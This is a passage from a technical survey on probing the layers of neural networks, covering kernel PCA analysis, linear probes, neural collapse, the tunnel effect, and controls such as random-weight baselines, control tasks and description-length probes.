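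Montavon and colleagues conclude that a network's structure controls how fast it forms the solution. The results show that structure matters, but it had opposite effects on the two collections. In 2010 they had also concluded that the best representations arise when a network separates the classes only in its last layers. On CIFAR, however, the plain network did this and had the worst test error of the three when trained on the full collection, at 48.1 percent against 46.8 for the pretrained network and 32.4 for the convolutional one.

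The transfer task in 2011 was to tell whether a picture was upside down. The result was the same as in 2010. Training on this task made digits and objects easier to identify in the first layers of the convolutional and pretrained networks, but not in the plain network.

With a higher learning rate (larger steps during training), the plain network separated the classes mostly in its first layers. Fewer units, a stronger penalty on the weights and longer training had the same effect. Montavon's thesis offers an explanation for the learning rate's effect. Large steps add noise to the weights, which hardly affects a unit whose output is already close to its maximum. Early layers that settle near this maximum reduce the data to a few crude categories, which the later layers mostly pass on. Montavon tested this by adding noise to training in three ways, and each time the first layer did most of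 the separating.

The images analyzed in the 2010 study were new to the network, but in 2011 the researchers analyzed the same 10,000 images on which they had trained it. They did test the linear model on images that weren't used to fit it, but the network had already been trained on those images and their labels. A network that has learned its training images almost perfectly will separate them in its last layer even if it does poorly on new ones, so the 2010 results are better evidence of how a network treats new input.

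### How it compares with an ordinary probe

Varying d reveals differences that an ordinary probe cannot detect. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with one cloud of points labeled in two ways. The cloud is more than three times as spread out along one direction as along the other (singular values 9.58 and 2.84). The first labeling divides the points along the long direction, and the second divides them along the short one. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly under either labeling, but the leading component alone is enough only for the first.

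For the same reason, a layer can improve its error curve just by stretching the direction that separates the classes, without changing their linear separability. The kernel method can also succeed where a linear probe fails, because its components can be nonlinear. At the XOR input, four kernel components give a perfect result, which no linear probe can do. A good score at large d therefore does not show that the classes are linearly separable in the layer.

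Using a Gaussian kernel also assumes that examples close together in the layer usually belong to the same class. This is a poor assumption for raw pixels, where moving an object slightly can greatly change the distance between two images. Montavon and colleagues reason that if a problem is complicated under this kernel at the input but simple at a later layer, the network must have dealt with things like position and orientation in between.

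An ordinary probe grows with the number of activations, while the size of the matrix K depends only on the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, K has 10⁸ entries, which take up 800 megabytes at 8 bytes each. Doubling the number of examples quadruples the memory needed, and a full eigendecomposition then takes about eight times as much computation. Partly for this reason, Montavon and colleagues used only 2,500 examples to compute their components in 2010.

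In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) used ordinary PCA, which avoids the large matrix. They studied ResNet-18, a convolutional network that classified 92.5 percent of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. After each of the network's eight blocks, they trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on the d leading components. From the sixth block on, two or three components were enough to reach 90 percent of the best accuracy. In the second half of the network, the components needed to reach that level accounted for only 20 to 40 percent of the variance.

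Up to the fourth block, however, the linear classifier kept improving until it had all the components, so the weak ones held information about the label. Two other classifiers, which compare a picture with its nearest neighbors or with the average of each class, gained nothing after about 100 components. The linear classifier's result does not contradict Braun and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the components of a kernel that suits the problem, because ordinary PCA may not suit the early layers. Given that result, we should not treat a layer's weak components as noise without checking.

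A high eigenvalue also doesn't show that the network uses a component. For example, the XOR hidden layer can include the extra unit h3, which is 100 when x1 is 1 and 0 otherwise, and which the output ignores. With the kernel width still at 1, the two leading components now show only whether h3 is 0 or 100. The error curve changes from 0 throughout to 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, although the network computes the same thing as before. At the XOR input, by contrast, the network's answer depends entirely on the component with the lowest eigenvalue.

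The example also shows how much the kernel PCA result depends on the scale of individual units. Choosing σ from the distances corrects for a change in the scale of the whole layer, but not for one unit with a much wider range than the others. Harley and colleagues avoided this problem by standardizing every unit first.

### Comparing networks with the visual cortex

Neuroscientists took up the method because it works with few examples. Recording how a monkey's brain responds to a picture takes time, so they have thousands of pictures, while machine learning researchers may have millions. Braun and colleagues had shown that the leading components from a small sample are close to those from an unlimited one.

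In *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013) recorded from two areas of the macaque visual cortex, with 128 sites in area V4 and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). V4 is an intermediate stage of visual processing, and IT is the last stage of the pathway for recognizing objects. The researchers treated the responses at these sites like the activations of a layer. The macaques saw pictures of objects from seven categories, such as cars, faces and fruits, against unrelated backgrounds. In the hardest set, the objects varied widely in position, size and viewing angle.

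They fitted the model by least squares, plotted 1 − e(d) against the fraction of components used, and took the area under the curve as the score. If a representation were unrelated to the categories, the label would be spread evenly over the components, and the curve would be a straight line with an area of about 0.5 under it. The table gives some of their scores.

| Representation | Little variation | Medium | High |
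|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| V4 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Krizhevsky network (2012) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Le network (2012) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Simple model of early visual cortex | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The Krizhevsky network, a convolutional network trained on millions of labeled photographs, was the first model they had found to score higher than IT on the hardest pictures. The scores hardly differed on the easy pictures, where even the simple model did well.

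This comparison favored the network, because the researchers had all 4,096 of its features and only a noisy sample of the brain's neurons. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, corrected for both. They used 80 recording sites and 80 network features at a time, and added noise to the features to match the noise in the recordings. They also replaced the sharp cutoff at d with kernel ridge regression, which keeps all the components but shrinks the weaker ones more. It multiplies component i by λ_i/(λ_i + α), and a smaller α allows a more complex boundary. They measured the error on each picture with a model fitted to all the others.

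After these corrections, only the network built by Zeiler and Fergus in 2013 matched IT, and the Krizhevsky network fell below it. Both networks did better than IT when IT was measured with recordings from 40 single neurons, which are noisier. A linear classifier ranked the representations nearly the same way, so in this case a simple probe would have led to the same conclusion.

Two representations can make the object category equally easy to read and still differ in most other respects, so the networks' high scores do not mean that they work as the brain does. Cadieu and colleagues also tried to predict the responses at each IT site from each network's features, and no network accounted for all of the predictable variation.

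### Other uses

In *Learning Feature Hierarchies with Centered Deep Boltzmann Machines*, Montavon and Müller (2012) applied the analysis to networks that learn to model images without labels. They averaged e(d) over all values of d to get one score per layer. This makes many networks easier to compare, but a layer that does well with few components can get the same score as one that needs many and then does better.

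Kulkarni and Karande (2017), in *Layer-wise training of deep networks using kernel similarity*, used the measurement as a training goal. They trained one layer at a time to bring its kernel matrix as close as possible to an ideal one, in which two examples have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. They then ran the kernel analysis on 5,000 training images of digits and 5,000 of objects, and found that fewer components were enough at each new layer. This is unsurprising, since they had trained the layers to produce such a matrix. The test accuracies are better evidence that the training worked. Their networks were about as accurate as ordinary networks of the same layout on digits, and more accurate on objects.

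A kernel can also come from the network itself. The neural tangent kernel treats two inputs as similar if the same small changes to the weights would affect the network's output similarly for both. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) plots the two leading components of this kernel before and after training. They were related to the labels only after training, both for handwritten digits and for an artificial problem in which the classes form stripes. Two components were enough to separate the stripes, but not the digits.

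## Do deeper layers always predict the label better?

Deeper layers usually predict the label better if the network was trained to predict that label on the same kind of data. Evidence for this comes from ResNet-50, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Alain and Bengio fitted one probe to the network's input and one to the output of each of its 16 blocks. The table shows the share of validation photographs each probe misclassified. Random guessing would give an error of 0.999.

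| Place in the network | Channels | Probe error, in order of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error falls at 15 of the 16 steps. However, the deeper probes had an advantage because averaging each channel over the picture gave them more features.

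Comparing layers of equal width removes this advantage, and the error still falls within every group. It falls by 0.63 from the first block to the last, with 0.53 of that coming from steps between layers of the same width and 0.10 from the three steps where the number of channels doubles. The error rises only once in the table, from 0.76 to 0.77, at one of these three steps. A change that small may only reflect how well the two probes were trained.

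Averaging also discards position, which probably makes the early layers look worse than they are. If Alain and Bengio treated the input like the other layers, its probe received only the picture's average red, green and blue values, so an error of 0.99 is to be expected.

Each ResNet block adds a correction to what it receives. Alain and Bengio wanted to know whether such a network refines one representation a little at a time or changes it fundamentally somewhere along the way. The gradual fall in probe error fits refinement but doesn't settle the question, because two layers can have similar errors and still represent the pictures very differently.

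The number of features can't be the only reason error falls with depth, because every probe on Inception v3 received exactly 1,000 activations, and after about two weeks of training the error still fell at almost every layer. Inception v3 also has a side branch with its own classifier, which helps with training. Partway through training, this shallower classifier was slightly more accurate than the main output. In a small network for handwritten digits, error also fell with depth, with one minor kink, and part of that trend was present even before training.

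### A network with 64 idle layers

Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault in a network. They built a network for recognizing handwritten digits with 128 layers of 128 units, far deeper than the task needs and too deep to train in the usual way. They then added a connection that carried the input straight to the second half of the network, which allowed it to learn the digits.

The training loss did not reveal a problem, but the probes detected nothing in the bypassed half that could help identify a digit, even though its weights were not zero.

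A failed linear probe does not normally prove that a layer lacks information. In this case, however, a linear classifier makes only about 8 percent errors on the raw images, so layers where a probe fails have lost linearly readable information that was present in the input. Deleting the bypassed half and checking that the network still works would confirm that it does not use these layers.

A layer's number also doesn't always reflect its place in the computation. In this example, the shortcut feeds the raw image into the middle of the network, so the 65th layer is effectively one of the first.

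### Why the classes move apart

The network's output layer is a linear classifier on the last hidden layer. Training lowers that classifier's loss, which directly pushes the last hidden layer to make the classes linearly separable. Training doesn't directly push earlier layers to do this. Alain and Bengio called the linear separability of the classes at those layers a "by-product" of training and found its regularity surprising.

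Later research described what the last hidden layer looks like if training continues after the network has classified every training example correctly. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho found that it approaches a very simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, list its four properties:

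- All examples of a class have nearly the same activations.
- The class means are equally far from their common center and point as far away from one another as possible.
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network picks the class whose mean is nearest.

With C classes, the angle between any two class means, measured from the center, has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, so each pair is 120 degrees apart. With ten classes, each pair is about 96 degrees apart.

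*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) measured how close each hidden layer comes to this arrangement in three kinds of network trained on five image collections. The class means moved farther apart from layer to layer through the whole depth of the networks. The spread within classes shrank mostly in the earlier layers and then leveled off, except on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where it showed no clear decrease during training.

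They also compared the network's answer for each image with the class whose mean was nearest in a given layer. For handwritten digits and house numbers, the two matched on every image well before the final layers. For CIFAR-100, they matched on every image only in the final layers. All these results are for training images, which the networks had learned almost perfectly, so for new images the two may not match until later layers.

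He and Su found a numerical regularity in 2023, which they called the law of data separation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, describe it as a geometric decrease. Let D_l be the spread within classes relative to the spread between them after layer l. Then

D_l ≈ ρ^l · D_0

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Each layer multiplies the relative spread by about the same factor. If ρ is 0.5, the spread falls to an eighth of its starting value after three layers and to about a thousandth after ten. On an ordinary plot, such a curve seems to flatten after the first few layers even though every layer still halves what is left. This may be part of the reason Parker and colleagues saw the spread level off.

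### What theory explains so far

The law is an observation, and He and Su did not derive it. Wang and colleagues derived a similar one for deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinear function between layers:

f(x) = W_L · … · W_2 · W_1 · x

A chain of L weight matrices can compute only what a single matrix could, but training divides the computation among all L matrices in a way that can be analyzed exactly. Wang and colleagues proved that the relative spread within classes shrinks at each layer by at least a factor of order ε²/n^(1/L), where n is the number of examples per class and ε measures how far the weight matrices are from having low rank. They also proved that the separation between classes, measured as one minus the largest cosine between two class means, grows in proportion to depth.

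The proof needs strong assumptions. The training examples must be nearly at right angles to one another, and there must be more input dimensions than examples. The weights must be as small as the task allows and evenly balanced across layers, which gradient descent tends to bring about. In experiments, the decrease still held approximately for real images and ordinary starting weights.

Gawade and colleagues replaced the assumptions about the weights with one about the data. Similarities between inputs must stay the same if we swap two examples of a class or swap two whole classes. Real data satisfy this only roughly. Under this assumption the relative spread again shrinks by a constant factor per layer, and for wide networks the total reduction after L layers of N units is about

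D_L / D_0 ≈ e^(−r·L/N)

The rate r depends on the data and on L/N, the ratio of depth to width. If r is 16, a network with 16 layers of 256 units reduces the relative spread to about 37 percent of its starting value. A network with 32 layers of 512 units does the same because its ratio is the same. When the researchers trained networks on artificial data with four classes, the spread fell more slowly than predicted in the first layers and then followed the formula.

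These theories explain why classes become more compact, but they cannot explain a fall in probe error like the one in ResNet-50. In a linear network, h_l = W_l · h_(l−1), so a probe with weights V on layer l computes V · W_l · h_(l−1). A probe on layer l−1 with weights V · W_l computes the same output, so the best linear probe never improves with depth in a linear network. Making classes linearly separable takes a nonlinear step, like the ReLU that solved XOR. Compact classes can still help a probe trained on limited data with a penalty on its weights.

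Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by training a network with three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Probes on the early ReLU layers already classified the training images almost perfectly. The linear layers then made the classes more compact, much as additional ReLU layers did in a comparison network.

### When the curve goes flat

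Ordinary image classifiers show the same division of labor if they are deep enough. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted probes to every layer of several networks and recorded the first layer where probe accuracy came close to the network's final accuracy.

| Network | Layers | Data | Layer reaching 95% of final accuracy | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
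| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

In VGG-19, a convolutional network, the first seven layers are enough to reach 98 percent of the final accuracy on CIFAR-10. Masarczyk and colleagues call the remaining layers the tunnel. Where the tunnel begins can depend heavily on the threshold. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 reaches 95 percent of its final accuracy at layer 20 but 98 percent only at layer 29.

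The length of the tunnel depends on how much depth the task needs. Fully connected networks of different depths all did most of the separation by about the fourth layer, and adding layers only made the tunnel longer. Tunnels were shorter for tasks with more classes, but the number of training images made little difference to their length.

The representation keeps changing inside the tunnel even though the probe's accuracy hardly changes. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which a layer's activations vary more than a thousandth as much as they do in the direction of greatest variation. In the fully connected network and VGG-19, this count fell to about ten, the number of classes. In VGG-19, the examples of each class also moved closer together while the class centers moved apart, as in neural collapse.

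This compression makes the representation less useful for other tasks. The researchers fitted new probes to networks trained on CIFAR-10, using ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, probe accuracy was highest just before the tunnel and then declined. Differences between kinds of truck don't help separate trucks from ships, so a network trained to do that can discard them, but a probe can't identify pickup trucks without them.

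The finished network depends on its tunnel layers, even though their weights changed little during training. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset those weights to their values before training, the network's performance dropped sharply. But the task itself hardly needs these layers, since a probe on layer 7 does almost as well without them. Resetting weights is also a harsh test, because it can scramble a signal that the tunnel otherwise passes on intact.

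### Should every layer separate the classes as well as possible?

If separability grows as a by-product of training, training each layer directly for it might produce a better network. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, trained convolutional networks this way, one layer at a time. They placed a temporary classifier on each new layer, trained the two together, then froze the layer and added the next. When the classifier is linear, each layer is trained to maximize almost exactly what a linear probe measures.

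Under this method, the training loss should never increase with depth, as long as the new layer keeps the picture at full resolution. The new layer can always copy the one below, because a ReLU leaves positive activations unchanged. On ImageNet, the correct class was among the five highest scores for about 23 percent of pictures at the first layer and about 80 percent at the eighth.

They then gave the temporary classifier one or two hidden layers of its own. Each layer now had to be useful to a small network instead of a linear classifier, and the finished networks were more accurate.

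| Temporary classifier | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.3% | 58.1% |
| One hidden layer | 90.4% | 65.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 91.7% | 69.7% |

This comparison is not quite fair, because the last temporary classifier stays in the finished network, so a larger one adds layers. Belilovsky and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the layers of networks of equal depth. Linear separability rose fastest at first in the networks trained with linear classifiers, but it leveled off lower. The deeper the temporary classifier, the more slowly separability rose at first and the higher it ended.

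Some patterns are poor predictors of the class on their own but become useful once later layers combine them. An early layer trained only to make the classes separable at that point may discard these patterns. An early layer can therefore separate the classes too well, and a network with a lower probe score at its third layer may still be better than one with a higher score.

### Pretrained models often peak earlier

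Many recent studies probe models for labels they weren't trained to predict. For example, a researcher may probe a language model, which was trained to predict the next token, for the topic of a news story. In such cases, a middle layer often predicts the label best.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several language models on 32 text tasks. In nearly every task, at least one middle layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement was between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the model. Not all of these scores come from probes, since the tasks included grouping similar texts and ranking search results as well as classification.

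They suggest that the final layers specialize in the training task, while middle layers have removed noise without yet discarding much of general use. To measure this, they computed the entropy of a prompt's token vectors:

S = −Σ p_i · log p_i

Here p_i is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the sum of all eigenvalues of the token similarity matrix. The entropy is low if a few directions account for most of the differences between tokens. It dipped in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of models that generate text from left to right, but changed much less in BERT, which processes text in both directions at once. This compression makes tokens within a single text alike, while the compression in the tunnel effect makes examples of the same class alike.

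Odonnat and colleagues found smaller gains for language models in a study of more than 144,000 probes. They tested nine models on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for four of the models. Here, the usual place to probe is the residual stream after the last block.

| Model | Residual stream, last block | Residual stream, 60% depth | Second normalization layer, 60% depth | Best place found |
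|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

The best place to probe beat the usual one by up to about 4 points, although the researchers chose it by its test score, which slightly inflates its advantage. Depth explains only part of this advantage. Moving from the last block to 60 percent depth within the residual stream changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points across the nine models. Probing the second normalization layer at the same depth raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points over the usual place.

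A normalization layer mostly rescales each token's vector, so its output is unlikely to contain information that the residual stream lacks at that point. The probes in these tests were trained on only 8 to 16 examples per class, and rescaling may have made the activations easier to learn from with so little data. If so, more training data would shrink the gain.

Results differed for image models. Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 of them on 18 datasets and found gains of up to about 10 points, but the best place to probe was most often in the last block. Counting all depths together, the feedforward module's inner activations were the best kind to probe in 65 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the residual stream.

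The gains were largest for pictures unlike those the model had learned from. In a DINOv3 model with 307 million parameters, no other place in the network improved on the usual one for flowers or pet breeds, but the best place gained 7 points for quick line drawings. Across the 18 collections, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.87 with difficulty, defined as the usual probe's average error. Part of this correlation arises because a probe that is already accurate has little room to improve. The usual probe was 99.7 percent accurate on the flowers.

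### Why the last layer falls behind

Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training causes accuracy to peak in the middle layers of some models. When they probed five image models on ImageNet, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in every model except AIM. AIM is trained autoregressively, which means it learns to predict the next patch of a picture from the patches before it, much as a language model predicts the next token.

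Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that the four models with rising curves had already seen ImageNet pictures in training, which is a problem for this test. They probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, trained to classify ImageNet pictures, on other collections. The last layers did well on flowers, but on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy speckle noise, accuracy peaked earlier and then declined. This model was not autoregressive, so a peak can arise without autoregressive training, though such training may also contribute.

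They then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on the collection they wanted to probe, and fitted new probes. Accuracy now rose toward the last layer, even for the noisy pictures. The larger study by Odonnat and colleagues reports this experiment for four collections: flowers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with altered contrast, and CIFAR-10 with speckle noise.

This is better evidence than the correlation with difficulty, because the architecture and the pictures stay the same and only the training changes. Part of the result was expected, since fine-tuning trains the last layer to make these labels linearly separable, so a probe there should do well. It is less obvious that probe accuracy would also rise steadily through the middle layers, as it did in Alain and Bengio's networks. The experiment covers only one fairly small image model, so a separate test would be needed to show whether language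 models behave the same way.

Together with the tunnel effect, the result suggests that the shape of the curve depends largely on how well the probe's task matches the network's training. The curve rises and may then flatten if they match, but if they differ, the later layers can discard distinctions the probe needs or rearrange them so that a linear probe can no longer use them.

### What a peak says about where a decision is made

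A peak in probe accuracy shows the layer where a particular probe best predicts its target, given its training examples and the way the researcher combined the tokens. This helps in choosing features for a new task, but it is much weaker evidence about where the network makes a decision, and often the network makes no such decision. For example, a language model can continue a news story without having to name its topic. If a topic probe is most accurate at 60 percent depth, the topic is easy to read there, but the model may use it for many word choices or for none.

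Even if the network does predict the probe's target, the probe and the network can be equally accurate and still give different answers. Suppose a probe on a middle layer and the network each classify 90 percent of new pictures correctly. If they never misclassify the same picture, they disagree on 20 percent of the pictures. Parker and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each layer's nearest class with the network's answer. Alain and Bengio's error rates measure only how often the probes differ from the correct labels.

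If probe accuracy declines after its peak, the later layers may have lost the information, or they may still hold it in a form that a linear probe, or an average over tokens, misses.

The flat part of a curve supports a stronger conclusion in a network without shortcuts. In VGG-19, everything that reaches the output has to pass through layer 7. If a probe there is nearly as accurate as the network, then the first seven layers have already made the classes nearly as separable as the full network does. The output still depends on the 12 layers that follow, as the reset experiment showed, and those layers could change the answer for individual pictures. In a network with shortcuts, such as the one with 64 idle layers, information can bypass a layer, so probing that layer may show little about how information reaches the output.

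## How much of a probe's accuracy is owed to the trained network?

A probe can score well even if the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before training it. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified about 8 percent of new digits, while probes on the untrained layers reduced this to about 2 percent. Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU.

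Random layers help for the same reason that the hidden layer helped with XOR. A ReLU unit with random weights is zero on one side of a random boundary and rises steadily on the other, so a probe on such units can have a boundary that bends, unlike the flat boundary of a probe on the pixels. Although no unit is tuned to digits, a weighted sum of many units can follow the border between two digits fairly closely.

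### How many labelings can a flat boundary fit?

With enough features, a probe can also fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of dividing N points into two classes a flat boundary can reproduce. With d features, the number is

2 · Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three of them lie on a line. Four points in a plane have 16 possible labelings, and the formula gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14. For the corners of a square, the two that fail are XOR and its reverse.

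A probe with 4,096 features can fit every labeling of up to 4,097 points in general position, and half of all labelings of 8,194. The share then falls quickly, to below one in a quadrillion at 9,000 points. A perfect training score on 4,000 examples is therefore no evidence that the labels are related to the activations, but on 9,000 examples it would be strong evidence.

Alain and Bengio worried about this problem because other researchers had just shown that very large networks can fit random labels on ImageNet. They wrote that a probe's measurements would be meaningless if it did the same. Using fewer features makes this less likely, and testing on held-out data reveals it, because a probe that has memorized random labels does no better than chance on new examples. But the untrained digit network's 2 percent error was measured on new digits, so memorization does not explain it.

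### Comparing with an untrained copy

One way to check is to fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has had no training, so the probe's accuracy on it comes from the input, the architecture and the probe itself.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared probes on trained and random layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo's embedding layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and two further layers add context. For the random version, they kept the trained embeddings but replaced the weights above them with random matrices. The table shows probe accuracy in percent. The last column is the random layer's gain over the embeddings divided by the trained layer's gain.

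| Property | Embeddings | First layer, random | First layer, trained | Share of gain without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 72% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 16% |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 31% |

A network with random weights still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbors. This mixing accounts for most of a probe's accuracy on parts of speech and grammatical relations, but training matters far more for recognizing types of phrase. We couldn't see this difference from the trained network's scores alone.

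### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much the probe itself contributes to its accuracy. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by recognizing each word and memorizing a tag for it. Testing on new sentences does not reveal this memorization, because most of their words also occur in the training data.

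To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "cat" gets the tag for verbs, every "cat" in the training and test data counts as a verb. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer. In the second task, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe for that task is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by combining their vectors through a single weight matrix.

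| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

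For parts of speech, adding a large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Cutting that hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most common way to limit such probes, but it usually did not make them more selective.

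Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe has memorized its answers. On grammatical dependence, a probe with two hidden layers reached 92.8 percent accuracy even with settings chosen for selectivity, compared with 91.0 percent for the bilinear probe. The network may therefore encode some information about sentence structure in a form that the simpler probe can't extract.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second and 96.3 on an untrained layer placed on top of the embeddings. The second layer was hardly better than the untrained one on this task, but on the control task the probe scored 65.2 percent on the second layer and 75.7 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the second layer relies less on recognizing words. This is plausible,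 but the control task measures only how much a probe can memorize, and a probe trained on real tags may memorize less than it could.

In a control task, each word must keep the same random label wherever it appears. If every occurrence got a new random label, any probe would score at chance on new text, and the control could not measure the probe's capacity. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs.

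A good control result also doesn't rule out that the probe computes the property itself, because a probe can do this without memorizing words. For example, a probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR.

### Description length

Voita and Titov measured how much data or how large a probe is needed to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With 45 parts of speech and no probe, each label takes about 5.5 bits (log₂ 45). If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, the label takes −log₂ p bits.

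Bob does not have the trained probe, so its cost has to count too. In the online version of the method, Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to send the next 0.1 percent. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the amount of data each time. The total cost is

L = t₁·log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block)

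Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the labels in the next block. The total is small if the probe learns the task from few examples. A second version, which directly counts the code length of the probe's weights, gave similar totals.

Voita and Titov applied the online version to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for real parts of speech first and for the control task second.

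| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate for random tags than for real ones. This makes sense because an embedding determines the word and therefore its random tag, whereas the real tag can depend on the sentence. Voita and Titov, however, treat the result as a failure of accuracy as a measure. Description length shows that the probe needs far more data to memorize the random tags. It also stayed stable when they changed the random seed, whereas the accuracy ranking of the first and second layers sometimes flipped.

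Probes scored by description length still need a comparison with an untrained network. For parts of speech, ELMo's first layer with random weights achieves 68 percent of the trained layer's gain in accuracy and nearly as much, 62 percent, of its saving in bits. For semantic roles, it achieves 31 percent of the gain in accuracy but only about 9 percent of the saving in bits, so description length shows the advantage of training much more clearly for that task.

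### Should the probe be as accurate as possible?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of restraining the probe. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. A probe gives a lower bound:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property without the representation, and H_q(T|R) is the probe's cross-entropy. No probe can overestimate the information, so the one with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate, however complicated it is. On this definition, a representation encoding the property and a probe learning the task are the same thing, so Hewitt and Liang's question of which one has happened makes no sense.

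Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their definition. The language model BERT almost certainly never gives two different sentences identical activations, so its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. Mutual information therefore cannot show that BERT has made that information easier to extract. They conclude that probing may not be well grounded and that researchers need a formal definition of ease of extraction.

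"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes comparing BERT's activations with a reduced version that keeps only the identity of the word. The full activations gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations, the estimate was higher in every language tested, but by at most 12 percent. In theory, the full activations can never contain less information than the word alone, but the estimated difference can be negative because the probes extract only part of the information. The estimates therefore partly reflect how easy the information is to extract, even when the goal is to measure the total.

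Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction by splitting the probe's loss into parts:

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

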